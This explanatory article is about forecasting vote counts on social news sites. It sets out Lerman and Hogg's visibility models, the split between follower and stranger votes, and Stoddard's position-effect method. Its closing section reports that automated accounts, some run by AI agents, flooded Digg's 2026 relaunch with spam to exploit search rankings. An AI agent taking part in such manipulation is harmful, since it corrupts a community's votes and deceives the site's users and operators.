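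The results for the other rules are harder to apply to real sites. People with similar tastes like similar posts, so early votes should carry some information under collaborative filtering. Morini and colleagues cite research in which collaborative filtering favoured items that were already popular. Their simulation also left out reposts and people's tendency to notice posts near the top of a feed. With a larger population of 10,000 users, popularity ranking that reserved places for followed accounts behaved much more like site-wide ranking, so 0.77 may be too low for a large site.

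### What X and Reddit disclose

X (2026) has published code and a description of its For You feed, updated on May 15, 2026. The feed combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the site. For each post, a neural network predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author or take various other actions. The system then calculates:

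**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) for all actions**

Actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights. The system also removes old posts and posts the user has already seen, and lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. The description doesn't give the weights or the age limit.

This kind of selection can mislead even a forecaster who knows exactly how many people saw a post. Suppose a feed first shows a post to the 1,000 users most likely to enjoy it, and 10% vote for it. The feed then shows the post to 10,000 other users, and 2% vote for it. A forecast based on the first group's voting rate would predict 1,000 votes from the second group, which casts only 200.

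Published code can also go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often adjust their ranking weights, and that Twitter (now X) had already updated its weights file once since releasing the code in 2023. Social Media Today reports that X did not keep its promise to maintain that code. When X released new code in January 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

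Reddit discloses less. *Reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works* (Broderick and Bumas, 2024) reported that the company had released almost no information about changes to its voting system since closing its source code in 2017. Reddit did say, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, that its old "Best" order used upvotes, downvotes, a post's age and the time a user spent in a community. It replaced that order in the mobile home feed with a personalised one based on machine learning. For r/popular, Chan and colleagues could only infer that the score probably uses recency, votes and the rate of comments.

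On October 28, 2026, Reddit announced that it was splitting its home feed into two feeds, Following and For You. *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Following shows only posts from communities the user has joined, while For You mixes these with personalised recommendations. A post's early votes can therefore come from members of its community or from people Reddit recommended it to, and the total doesn't show how many came from each group.

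### Signs of distortion

A sudden change in the slope of an item's vote curve is often the easiest sign of a display effect to spot. On Digg, the curve turned sharply upward at promotion. Posts on r/popular typically hold the same rank for several minutes and then jump to a distant one. News or a link from another site can also cause a burst of votes, so it helps to record an item's position along with its vote count. The display is a likely cause if the position changes before the votes speed up, while a cause outside the site is more likely if the votes speed up first, even if the extra votes then improve the item's position.

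Another sign is that results depend on the hour of submission. Some of this effect comes from the number of users online, which the activity clock corrects for, but the site's lists also move at different speeds during the day. On Digg, Lerman and Hogg found that the time items spent on each page followed the same daily pattern as voting. A forecaster can check for the effect by grouping past items by submission hour and comparing their counts at the same age. People may submit different things at night, so comparing counts for the same link submitted at several hours would give better evidence.

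After a redesign, forecasts may become consistently too high or too low for many items at once. The mix of successful items can also change, as it did on r/all, Reddit's list of the most upvoted posts across its communities. Broderick and Bumas found that almost 90% of the top monthly posts in the second half of 2023 came from accounts that regularly reposted old material, compared with 27% in the first months of 2024.

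Reddit denied trying to remove reposts. A spokesperson said better automatic moderation might be one explanation, but acknowledged that a test of faster loading "alters what people see and when" and so affects which posts rank higher. Whatever the cause, a forecast fitted to the 2023 posts would have favoured reposting accounts just as they were losing their advantage.

Hogg and Lerman warned that a model of a site needs new estimates when the site's algorithms or interface change. After a redesign, the forecaster also has to recalculate a simple multiplier from newer items, and can't do so until enough of them have reached their final counts.

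## Estimating interest separately from visibility

Ten early votes are a stronger sign of interest if 50 people saw the item than if 500 did. Outsiders couldn't count an item's viewers on Digg, but they could estimate the number from the site's layout. Lerman and Hogg used this approach in a forecasting method in 2010. They estimated how many users came across an item at each moment, then found the level of interest that best explained its early votes. They used that level to predict how many more votes the item would gain as its visibility changed.

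### The voting equation

The model applies the rule that votes equal views times interest to each moment of an item's life:

**dN/dt = r × (ν_front + ν_new + ν_followers)**

N is the item's vote count, dN/dt is its growth rate in votes per hour, and *r* is the item's interest. The three ν terms in brackets are the numbers of users per hour who see the item on the front page, the new-items list and the followers' page.

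The first two rates depend on the item's position:

**ν_front = ν × f(p)** after promotion, and zero before it

**ν_new = c × ν × f(q)** before promotion, for up to 24 hours

Here ν on its own is the number of users who visit Digg per hour, and *c* is the share of them who look at the new-items list. The item is on page *p* of the front-page list or page *q* of the new-items list, and *f* is the share of a list's readers who get that far. Both page numbers rise steadily with time and can be fractions. *f* is 1 at the top of the first page, 0.41 halfway down that page, and 0.16 at the top of the second page.

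Followers need a separate equation because their number changes with every vote:

**ν_followers = ω × s**

**ds/dt = −ω × s + a × N^(−b) × dN/dt**

The variable *s* is the number of followers who could see the item but haven't yet. It starts at *S*, the submitter's number of followers. Each follower visits at an average rate of ω (omega), so the first term on the right subtracts the followers who have seen the item. The second term adds the followers that each new voter brings. An item with one vote gains about 51 potential viewers from the next vote, one with ten votes gains 12, and one with 40 gains five. The number falls because many of a later voter's followers already follow an earlier voter.

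The table gives the published values, converted from minutes to hours.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν | Users visiting Digg | 600 an hour | Chosen to fit |
| c | Share who look at the new-items list | 0.3 | Chosen to fit |
| ω | Rate at which each follower visits | 0.12 an hour | Chosen to fit |
| μ, λ | Shape of the page-view curve *f* | 0.6, 0.6 | Chosen to fit |
| a, b | New followers per vote | 51, 0.62 | Measured |
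| h | Votes needed for promotion | 40 | Approximated from the data |
| k_new | Movement down the new-items list | 3.6 pages an hour | Measured |
| k_front | Movement down the front-page list | 0.18 pages an hour | Measured |
| S | Submitter's followers | Differs by item | Taken from Digg |
| r | Interest | Differs by item | Fitted to the item's votes |

The values "chosen to fit" are the least reliable in the table because, as Hogg and Lerman acknowledge, the data did not constrain them strongly. For example, an ω of 0.12 means that 90% of a new voter's followers return to Digg within 19 hours, which is plausible, but nobody outside Digg could check it.

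### From early votes to a forecast

Only *r* and *S* differ between items, and Digg's pages showed *S*, so *r* is the one unknown. The forecaster tries different values of *r*, calculates the vote count each would have produced by now, and keeps the value whose count is closest to the real one. The model then continues from the present in small time steps. At each step it works out the item's position, adds up the views from the three sources, multiplies them by *r* to get new votes, and adds the new voters' followers. The model moves the item to the front page if its count reaches 40 within a day and removes it otherwise.

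As a simplified example, suppose two items each gain ten votes in their first four hours. The submitter of the first has no followers, and the submitter of the second has 300. Assume that everyone who opens a list sees all of its first page and nothing beyond it, and ignore the followers of later voters.

Each item spends 16.7 minutes on the first page of the new-items list, where 180 users an hour see it, so each gets 50 views there. The second item also gets views from the submitter's followers. Within four hours, 1 − e^(−0.12 × 4), or 38%, of them visit, adding 114 views for a total of 164.

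| | No followers | 300 followers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes gained in four hours | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated views | 50 | 164 |
| Interest (r) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Views on the first front page | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Votes from the first front page | about 670 | about 200 |

Direct extrapolation would give both items the same forecast, but the model predicts that the first will gain more than three times as many votes on the front page if Digg promotes both. Each item still needs about 30 more votes to get there, and the 300 followers make that easier for the second item even though it is less interesting. The promoted items of May 2006 followed this pattern weakly, with a correlation of −0.13 between interest and the submitter's number of followers. Submitters with few followers tended to need more interesting items to reach the front page.

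The first simplification affects the forecasts less than it seems to. In the full model, an item loses visibility as it moves down the first page and keeps a little on later pages. Its total views on each list are 60% of the simplified figure, or 30 instead of 50 on one list and 2,000 instead of 3,333 on the other. For the item with no followers, estimated interest rises to 0.33, which offsets the lost front-page views and leaves the forecast at about 670. Most of the other item's early views came from followers and don't change, so its estimated interest rises less and its forecast falls to about 140.

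Leaving out the followers of later voters matters more. If the ten votes arrive at an even pace, the published formula adds about 200 followers, of whom about 50 would visit within the four hours. Adding those 50 views to the simplified totals lowers the first item's interest to 0.10 and the second's to 0.05. The front-page forecasts become about 330 and 160, so the first item's forecast is about twice the second's instead of more than three times as large.

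With so few votes, chance also makes the estimate of interest imprecise. An item that averages five votes from 50 views will sometimes get ten, and so will one that averages 18. Ten votes from 50 views are therefore compatible with any interest from about 0.10 to 0.37, even if the estimate of 50 views is exact.

In later models, Lerman and Hogg reduced this problem by combining an item's early votes with the range of interest found among past items. The logarithm of *r* followed a bell curve, and about two-thirds of the estimates for items promoted in May 2006 were between 0.12 and 0.30. An estimate far outside the usual range is more likely to result from luck, so the calculation moves it towards the typical value. This adjustment is large for an estimate based on three votes and very small for one based on 300.

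The same calculation can give a range of forecasts instead of a single number. For June 2009, Hogg and Lerman drew 1,000 sets of interest values consistent with each item's early votes, ran the model with each set, and kept the middle 95% of the results. Items with wide ranges generally had large errors, so a wide range was a useful warning. However, some errors were much larger than the range because it accounted only for uncertainty about interest, not for events such as a vote from someone with an exceptional number of followers.

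### Results on Digg

Hogg and Lerman first checked whether the equations could reproduce complete vote histories. One item came from a submitter with five followers and had an estimated interest (*r*) of 0.51. The equations give it about 2,000 views on the front page, 30 on the new-items list and 2,400 through followers, resulting in about 2,250 votes. The item finished with 2,229. Across all 510 promoted items of May 2006, the typical error was 14%, or 109 votes. Hogg and Lerman estimated each item's *r* from the same votes that they then used to test the model, so these results are not forecasts.

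For the forecasts, Lerman and Hogg estimated *r* from early votes only. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual final counts.

| Items | Visibility model | Direct extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 510 promoted items, May 2006, from the first four readings | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 201 promoted items, June 2006, from the first 20 votes | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 159 new items with at least ten votes, June 2006 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

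The model was more accurate than direct extrapolation each time, but only slightly for promoted items in June. Its typical error was 593 votes, compared with 610, and a linear fit to its forecasts explained 23% of the variation in final counts, compared with 19%. An error of 593 votes is large, since most of these items finished with 500 to 1,500 votes. The gain was greater for new items, probably because Digg promoted some of them and not others. Direct extrapolation cannot anticipate the jump in votes at promotion.

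Lerman and Hogg also compared their model with a weaker form of direct extrapolation than Szabo and Huberman used. Lerman and Hogg extrapolated from the rate of votes since submission, whereas Szabo and Huberman started from promotion, when votes are much more informative. Lerman and Hogg could not do the same because their records often ended less than an hour after promotion. The comparison shows that modelling visibility improves predictions from votes cast early in an item's life, but it doesn't show that the model would beat a good multiplier once an item is on the front page.

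### Why the June forecasts were worse

The model's correlation for promoted items fell from 0.87 in May to 0.49 in June. The correlation for direct extrapolation fell almost as much, from 0.75 to 0.44, so most of the drop probably came from a harder task rather than a fault in the model.

The main difference was how long each item had been up when its early votes were counted. Many of the fourth readings in May came many hours after submission, when some items could already have been on the front page. Their "early" votes would then have included part of the jump that the forecast was supposed to predict. In June, the first 20 votes usually came before an item reached the front page. The correlation of 0.87 therefore overstates how accurate forecasts are while an item is still new.

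Lerman and Hogg also used the visitor numbers and other values from May to make the June forecasts. They counted followers differently in the two months. For May, they had follower counts for Digg's 1,020 top-ranked users and assumed that everyone else had none. For June, they counted only followers who had voted recently. The same submitter could have a different *S* under each definition, which would change the estimate of interest.

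The fixed promotion threshold also caused errors. Digg promoted some June items well before they had 40 votes, and items that reach the front page earlier generally get more votes. In both months, the model also wrongly predicted that some items would stay on the new-items list, so its forecasts were close to zero for items that finished with hundreds or thousands of votes. Lerman and Hogg suggest giving a range of forecasts to allow for uncertainty about the promotion rule.

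The model also introduces error by assigning every new voter the average number of additional followers. A vote from Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, exposed an item to far more people than the average vote did. The model would underestimate the views that followed, and the extra votes would make its estimate of interest too high. Lerman and Hogg knew how many followers each voter had, and they proposed using those numbers instead of the average as an improvement.

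The model's best-known result is that it correctly classified 95% of the May items as promoted or not promoted by Digg. But it used an *r* fitted to each item's votes up to two days after submission or to the end of the data, whichever came first. For a promoted item, those votes could include hundreds from the front page. A high count after promotion produced a high *r*, which was then used to "predict" the promotion. The 95% therefore shows that the equations can fit promoted and unpromoted items with the same set of values, but it doesn't measure how accurately the model forecasts promotion. Answering "not promoted" every time would have been right for 76% of the sample, even though it contained an unusually large share of promoted items (510 out of 2,152).

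### What outsiders can't see

The model requires the promotion rule and the number of people who visit each page, which the site's access logs record. Digg published neither, and it kept the rule secret partly to stop submitters from gaming it. An outsider can estimate both, but errors in those estimates carry over into *r*.

The scale of *r* is especially uncertain. If twice as many people visited Digg as the model assumes, every *r* should be half as large, and the predicted votes would hardly change. One version of the model assumed 600 visits an hour, and the median interest of promoted items was 0.19. A later version for June 2006 assumed 70,000 active users and about 14,000 visits an hour, and its median for users who did not follow an earlier voter was 0.018. For June 2009, with about 40,000 visits an hour, that median was 0.0018. Most of this roughly hundredfold drop comes from the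 assumed audience, so *r* is useful only for comparing items within the same model.

An error that affects all items equally does little harm to such comparisons, but many errors affect some items more than others. The 2010 model assumes 600 visits an hour at all times, although the voting rate in June 2006 varied about fourfold over a day. An item submitted during a quiet period would get fewer views than the model assumes, so it would look less interesting than it was. Lerman and Hogg corrected for this in their next version by measuring time with the activity clock.

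It is harder to correct for routes to an item that a model leaves out. In the 2009 data, Hogg and Lerman found many votes for items that were far down the lists. The original model could explain these only if users clicked through an implausible number of pages. Digg also had a list of the most popular items of the past 24 hours, so they added this list to the model, along with a 5% chance of finding an item in some other way, such as through a link from a blog. Without these routes, the model would have overestimated interest in items that users had found elsewhere.

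Modern feeds have many more such routes, and the site may treat two nearly identical posts very differently. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with the same text in custom feeds on Bluesky. In 33% of the matched sets, a feed included one copy and left out another. On average, the better-ranked copy got 66% of the set's total exposure, and the gap was barely narrower among copies posted within 30 minutes of each other. Exposure was closely related to how often the feed had shown the author's earlier posts. A forecaster who estimated views only from the text and posting time would miss this difference in exposure and wrongly conclude that users preferred one copy.

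### Learning visibility from the votes

A forecaster who can't model a site's layout can try to estimate the effect of position from the votes. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, did this for Hacker News and several Reddit forums, where every user saw nearly the same ranking. He recorded positions and votes every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014.

The method works because items move. Suppose item A gets 20 votes in ten minutes at position 5 and ten votes in ten minutes at position 15. If nothing else has changed, position 15 gets half as many views as position 5. Item B then gets 12 votes in ten minutes at position 15, so it would probably have got 24 at position 5, and users who see it are 20% more likely to vote for it than for A. With thousands of observations, a computer can estimate the effects of all the positions and all the items together:

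**expected votes in ten minutes = e^(position effect + item effect)**

Adding the two effects in the exponent is the same as multiplying views by interest. The actual number of votes varies around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used for counts of independent events. Stoddard's full version also included the item's age and its current score, since users can see the score and may be influenced by it. This version accounted for 52% to 65% of the variation in the ten-minute vote counts he held back for testing.

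Unlike Lerman and Hogg's, this method doesn't require a guess about the number of visitors, but it gives only relative interest. It also requires observations of items in several positions, so it works better for judging items that have been on display for a while than for forecasting from the first ten votes. Sometimes it fails to separate interest from visibility. For the forums r/news and r/pics, the full version implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, apparently because it attributed the advantage of a high position to the item's score. Stoddard therefore dropped the score from the equation for those two forums.

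Social Protocols applies the same idea to live data. Its website, Quality News, collects ranks and votes from Hacker News every minute and shows each item's "upvoteRate", which adjusts its votes for visibility. The project has proposed that Hacker News use this measure in its ranking.

Current research still separates exposure from response and has to infer the exposure. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They estimated how many posts a user saw as a fixed baseline plus a multiple of the user's retweets in the previous month. They then divided these views among accounts according to how often each account posted and what similar users had retweeted. They used the user's past retweets of each account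 to estimate the chance that the user would retweet a post they saw from it.

This model described the next month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, in every month except March 2020, when Covid-19 broke out in Italy. But someone who read hundreds of posts and retweeted none would look almost the same as someone who hardly used Twitter. Pisani and colleagues designed the model to test changes to a platform, not to forecast individual posts.

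A machine-learning version of the idea uses no early votes at all. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrend*, predict a post's popularity with the equation:

**log(1 + engagement) = attractiveness + exposure**

One neural network estimates attractiveness from the post's images, video and text. Another estimates exposure from information such as the time of posting, the author's activity and how well similar earlier posts did. Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, adding the two parts is again equivalent to multiplying interest by views.

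The training data can't establish that the two parts of the forecast measure what they are named for. Ye and colleagues train the attractiveness network to match a post's observed popularity, which already includes the effect of exposure. If a site gives more exposure to videos of a certain kind, the network can learn to rate those videos as attractive, though the overall forecast may still be accurate.

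### Does r measure quality?

Lerman and Hogg treat *r* as an estimate of an item's inherent quality, but note that they could not measure quality directly. The items with the highest values in May 2006 included a finished Lego aircraft carrier (0.71) and instructions for folding a spider out of five dollar bills (0.70). Those with the lowest included a report on a possible DNA database of US workers (0.09) and a story about the Supreme Court and Yahoo (0.07). So *r* measures how readily the people who used Digg's technology section in 2006 voted for something, which is what a vote forecast needs. It doesn't measure accuracy or importance, and a different audience would produce different values.

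Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. An item about visualising the structure of websites finished with 1,204 votes but had an estimated *r* of 0.03. At that level of interest, it would have needed about 40,000 views, 20 times as many as the model's front page provides. The data for this item may have ended before most of its votes arrived, in which case the low *r* described only its slow start.

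The model also keeps *r* constant throughout an item's life, although people may lose interest in a story as it ages. Wu and Huberman explained the slowdown in votes on Digg as a loss of novelty. Lerman and Hogg's model produces a similar slowdown without any loss of novelty, because newer items push older ones down the list. Age and position changed together on Digg's front page, so it is difficult to distinguish the two explanations using votes alone.

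Hacker News offers a better test because rank there depends on votes as well as age, so items of different ages can occupy the same position. When Stoddard added age to the equation for Hacker News, the share of variation it explained rose from 51% to 63%. Votes there seem to slow with age for reasons other than position, such as regular visitors having already seen the item. On the Reddit forums, adding age made little difference or made the predictions slightly worse. A forecast that assumes constant interest is therefore likely to be too high for older items on some sites, but probably not all.

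Separating visibility from interest also assumes that an item's position doesn't change people's opinion of it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment based on Reddit's r/popular feed, gives this some support. It found that rank affected which posts people selected but had no statistically significant effect on how relevant or good they considered the posts. The experiment could have missed small effects, and opinions given in an experiment are not the same as votes.

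Stoddard defines quality more carefully, as the relative score an item would get if the site showed every item to the same number of users, without displaying votes or comments. Neither Reddit nor Hacker News has done this, so he checked his method on MusicLab, an experiment in which people could download songs by unknown artists. Some participants saw the songs ranked by downloads, and others saw them in random order without download counts. Using only data from the ranked lists, the method predicted each song's relative downloads in the random group very well, although it underestimated the totals.

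Estimated quality and final score had a rank correlation of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the Reddit forums. Few mediocre items became very popular, but items of similar quality often finished with very different scores. Luck in where an item appears in the ranking explains part of this. Stoddard looked at Hacker News items that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes and within 30 minutes of submission. Those that entered on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that entered on the second page.

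These correlations cover only items that received a reasonable amount of attention. Users submitted about 5,000 items to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The others got too few votes to estimate their quality, and Stoddard thinks a number of them were probably good.

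## Followers, strangers and bots among the first voters

Lerman and Galstyan studied the items that Digg promoted in June 2006. Items whose first ten votes came mostly from followers of the submitter or of an earlier voter usually ended with far fewer votes than items whose first ten came from strangers, who followed neither. The single-interest model does not account for this difference, because it treats every early vote alike.

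### Follower votes among the first ten

Researchers counted how many of the first ten votes on each item, after the submitter's own, came from followers. Followers cast at least half of those votes on 30% of the items. The median final vote count was lower for items with more early votes from followers, and this pattern was already visible in the first six votes.

Lerman and Galstyan then trained a decision tree, a program that sorts items with a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether an item would pass 520 votes. The tree used only how many of the first ten votes came from followers and how many followers the submitter had. They gave the counts for each branch in a conference talk.

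| Follower votes in the first ten | Submitter's followers | Items | Items that passed 520 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Any number | 130 | 125 (96%) |
| 5 to 8 | 85 or fewer | 30 | 22 (73%) |
| 5 to 8 | More than 85 | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| 9 or 10 | Any number | 18 | 0 |

The striking results in the top and bottom rows come from the same items used to build the tree. For a fairer test, Lerman and Galstyan repeatedly trained a tree on nine-tenths of the items and tested it on the rest. The trees classified 174 of the 207 items correctly, or 84%. Predicting that every item would pass 520 votes would have been right for 160 of them, or 77%.

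They first planned to set the threshold at 500 votes, but raised it because two items from top submitters finished with 505 and 507. Both items had five early follower votes, and the change moved them below the threshold, as the pattern would predict. Two items out of 207 make little difference to the result.

The harder test used new items that Digg had not yet promoted. Lerman and Galstyan kept the 48 that came from the site's 100 top-ranked users and had at least ten votes. Only five of these items later passed 520 votes. The tree identified four of the five but also wrongly picked 11 others, so it classified 36 of the 48 correctly. Predicting that no item would pass 520 votes would have been correct for 43.

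Eight of the 11 wrong picks were items that Digg never promoted, which had little chance of reaching 520 votes however much users liked them. Of the 14 items that Digg did promote, five passed the threshold. The tree picked seven of the 14, including four of those five. So 57% of these picks succeeded, compared with 36% of Digg's, and the tree needed only ten votes, while Digg generally waited for 40. This is encouraging, but a random choice of seven of the 14 would include at least four of the five successful items about 13% of the time.

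### Why follower votes predict less

Followers could find an item much more easily than strangers could, because it stayed on the friends page long after newer submissions had pushed it down the new-items list. If eight strangers voted for an item, a fairly large share of the few who saw it must have liked it. A submitter with hundreds of followers could get eight votes from them even if a much smaller share of those who saw the item liked it.

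Followers also chose whom to follow, presumably because they liked what those users submitted or voted for. Their votes are good evidence about the tastes of a group around the submitter, but weaker evidence about everyone else's. In Lerman and Galstyan's account, an item with wide appeal attracts unconnected users, who each expose it to a different set of followers, while an item with narrow appeal spreads only within one community.

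Lerman and Hogg found that in June 2006, followers cast only about 3% of the votes that items received after promotion to the front page. Strangers cast the rest, so an item's final count depended mainly on their interest, which a forecaster could hardly judge from ten votes cast by followers.

A single well-connected voter could create an exception to the pattern. One item from a submitter with few followers finished with only 185 votes, although items like it usually did very well. Kevin Rose, the user with the most followers, had voted for it early, and Lerman and Galstyan think the extra visibility helped it onto the front page.

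Top Digg users had large networks and voted for one another's submissions, which made it hard for the site's promotion rule to distinguish interesting items from those with popular submitters. After a controversy in September 2006 about how far these users dominated the front page, Digg changed the rule to take into account the "unique digging diversity" of an item's voters, which changed the mix of items on the front page. Lerman and Galstyan objected that Digg was discounting follower votes when it could have used them to help predict how popular an item would be.

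### Separate interest for followers and strangers

Counting follower votes ignores how many followers and strangers had a chance to vote. Lerman and Hogg dealt with this by extending their visibility model, giving each item one level of interest for followers (r_F) and another for strangers (r_N):

**follower votes per hour = ω × r_F × F**

**stranger votes per hour = ω × r_N × P × N**

F is the number of users who follow the submitter or an earlier voter and have not yet seen the item, and N is the number of strangers who have not seen it. Each user visits Digg at an average rate of ω, which Lerman and Hogg set at 0.2 visits an hour on the activity clock. P is the share of visiting strangers who reach the item's position in a list. The followers' equation has no P because the model assumes that followers always see the item when they visit. Each new vote moves some of the voter's followers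 from N to F.

An invented example shows why the split matters. Forty followers and 100 strangers have seen each of two items, and each item has ten votes. If Digg promotes them, another 300 followers and 10,000 strangers will see each one.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Follower votes so far | 8 | 2 |
| Stranger votes so far | 2 | 8 |
| Followers' interest (r_F) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Strangers' interest (r_N) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
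| Later follower votes | 60 | 15 |
| Later stranger votes | 200 | 800 |
| All later votes | 260 | 815 |

If we assumed a single level of interest, both items would have ten votes from 140 views, or 0.071 votes per view, and a forecast of about 740 more votes. That forecast is close for item B but nearly three times too high for item A.

Lerman and Hogg estimated followers' and strangers' interest in 178 promoted items from June 2006. The median strangers' interest was about 0.018. The median followers' interest was about 0.165, excluding 17 items with no follower votes. For a given item, followers' interest was typically 9.3 times strangers', but the ratio ranged from 0 to 87.

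Based on these medians, a typical item from a submitter with 100 followers gains about 16 votes an hour from strangers and three from followers while it is at the top of the new-items list. An hour later it is on the fourth page, where strangers add only about two votes an hour, so followers supply more than half of its new votes. If Digg promotes the item, strangers' votes jump to about 250 an hour, while the rate from followers hardly changes at first.

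### Niche items

An item's appeal to followers was almost uncorrelated with its appeal to strangers (−0.11, barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size). For June 2009, Hogg and Lerman again found only weak relationships. Strangers' interest had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the interest of the submitter's followers and 0.13 with that of other voters' followers.

Both samples contain only promoted items, which may hide a stronger relationship between followers' and strangers' votes. An item needed a few dozen votes to reach the front page, so one that strangers disliked got there only if followers liked it a lot. Items that neither group liked were never promoted, so they are missing from the data. Among all submissions, the items that followers liked may well have been the ones strangers liked too.

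Lerman and Hogg call an item "niche" if followers like it far more than strangers do. In June 2006, niche items tended to reach the front page with fewer votes than other items and then finish with low vote counts. The final count correlated at 0.72 with the ratio of strangers' interest to followers' interest. It correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.64, with the ratio of stranger votes to follower votes, which can be calculated without a model of visibility.

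A niche item may end with a low count even though its intended readers liked it better than anything else that day. A site that chooses items only by their expected final counts would miss it. Lerman and Hogg suggest that a site could feature such items on the followers' pages, where the people most likely to enjoy them would see them.

They also cite studies of blogs and the virtual world Second Life in which content that spread mainly through social links did not reach a wide audience. The pattern therefore isn't unique to Digg, but its strength on another site should depend on how that site shows users what the people they follow have liked.

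### Forecasts from the first ten votes

Lerman and Hogg compared several forecasts made from the first ten votes. The rank correlation measures how well a forecast orders the items by final popularity, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relationship. The last column gives the share of items for which the forecast was wrong about whether they would reach 500 votes.

| Method | Rank correlation with the final count | Wrong about 500 votes |
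|---|---|---|
| Direct extrapolation | 0.32 | 29% |
| Visibility model, one level of interest | 0.34 | 23% |
| Visibility model, two levels of interest | 0.46 | 18% |
| Two levels of interest and a prior | 0.53 | Not reported |

Adjusting for visibility alone improved the ranking only slightly. Most of the gain came from separating followers from strangers and from the prior, a correction based on the range of interest found in other items.

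Of the 178 items, 137 reached 500 votes, so predicting that every item would do so would have been wrong for only 41 of them (23%). The last column shows that direct extrapolation made more errors than this simple guess, the model with one level of interest did no better, and the model with two levels was wrong about 32 items. The two-level model was more useful for ranking the items than for deciding which would reach 500.

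The split also mattered less after more votes. With an item's first 216 votes, the model was wrong about 10% of items when it used two levels of interest and 12% when it used one. Many of those votes came after promotion, when nearly all voters were strangers, so even a single level of interest would mostly reflect strangers' tastes.

Using an item's first ten votes, the model also predicted whether Digg would promote it, with a 25% error rate. Lerman and Hogg report this figure alongside their tests on the 178 promoted items. If it covers the same items, every error was a promotion that the model failed to predict, and the figure doesn't show how often the model would wrongly predict a promotion. Wrongly predicted promotions could easily be the more common error, since Digg promoted only about one submission in 160 by 2010.

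### An item with no follower votes

The two-interest model has a problem when none of an item's first ten votes come from followers. The best-fitting value of r_F is then zero, so the model predicts that no follower will ever vote for the item. This prediction is reasonable if hundreds of followers have seen the item, but not if only one or two people had the chance to cast a follower vote, as may happen when the submitter has no followers.

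Lerman and Hogg solved this with the prior, which Bayes' rule combines with the item's own votes:

**plausibility of a value of r_F = how well it explains the votes × how common it is among items**

The second factor is the prior, the bell curve fitted to the logarithms of r_F. Values near 0.1 or 0.2 are common under this prior, and values near zero are very rare.

Suppose two followers have seen an item and neither voted for it. At the median interest of 0.165, this would happen about 70% of the time, so it gives little reason to think that followers dislike the item. The estimate then depends mostly on the prior. In Lerman and Hogg's example, the prior raised the estimate from zero to 0.086, about what their curve implies after two views without a vote. After 40 such views, the same calculation would give about 0.04, because that many views without a vote are real evidence of low interest.

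The difference matters if a user with 500 followers later votes for the item. If all those followers see it, the model predicts no votes from them with an estimate of zero, but about 43 with an estimate of 0.086, roughly as many as Digg required for promotion.

The prior hardly changed the estimates of strangers' interest, since most items had plenty of stranger votes. It improved the forecasts mainly by preventing a few extreme mistakes. But the rank correlation of 0.53 is probably slightly too high, because Lerman and Hogg calculated the prior from the same items they used in the test. A forecaster working in real time would have to calculate it from older items.

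### The submitter's followers and other voters' followers

For June 2009, Hogg and Lerman divided followers into two groups. Median interest was about 0.03 for people who followed the submitter and 0.10 for people who followed only a later voter, compared with 0.0018 for strangers. As with earlier estimates of interest, only the comparison between groups is informative.

Hogg and Lerman estimated that 57% of the submitter's followers looked at a new item before promotion, compared with 10% of other voters' followers. Multiplying these shares by each group's interest in the item gives a 1.7% chance that a visiting follower of the submitter would vote for it, and a 1% chance for a visiting follower of another voter. They interpret this to mean that people liked to check what a favourite submitter had posted, but that a friend's vote for somebody else's submission was a better sign that they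 would like it.

By 2009, followers were casting most of the few dozen votes that an item received before promotion. A forecaster looking at the first ten votes might find only two or three from strangers, even though strangers would cast the largest share of the final count. The next table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of votes from each group, 24 hours after promotion, for 89 items. All times are on the activity clock.

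| Time of forecast | Submitter's followers | Other voters' followers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At promotion | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Two hours later | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Six hours later | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The model was best at predicting the votes of the submitter's followers, who cast relatively few of the votes. Its forecasts of strangers' votes improved greatly in the first two hours after promotion. Part of this improvement was automatic, since the later forecasts already included the votes cast in those two hours. But this was also the first time that large numbers of strangers had seen the item.

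Votes from other voters' followers were the hardest to predict. An item starts with no such followers, and their number depends on who votes for it. The model uses an average number of followers per voter, which hurts its predictions most for these votes because more than half of the voters had no followers and a few had a great many.

### Digg's fake accounts in 2026

All these methods assume that each vote comes from a person who saw the item and liked it. When Digg reopened, it had to deal with votes that broke this assumption. Kevin Rose and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, launched a public test version on January 14, 2026, with public moderation logs and an open ranking algorithm. According to iPhone in Canada's *Digg Makes a Comeback* (2026), the site also used zero-knowledge proofs to check that activity was authentic. These cryptographic proofs let users show, for example,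 that they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are.

Digg closed the test version in mid-March, after two months. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained why in an open letter, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next*. Spammers had noticed that Google's search engine still gave weight to links from Digg, and automated accounts, some of them run by AI agents, arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and those of outside companies, but could not keep up. Mezzell wrote that a site that can't trust its votes and comments has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on", in a passage quoted by the Daily Dot.

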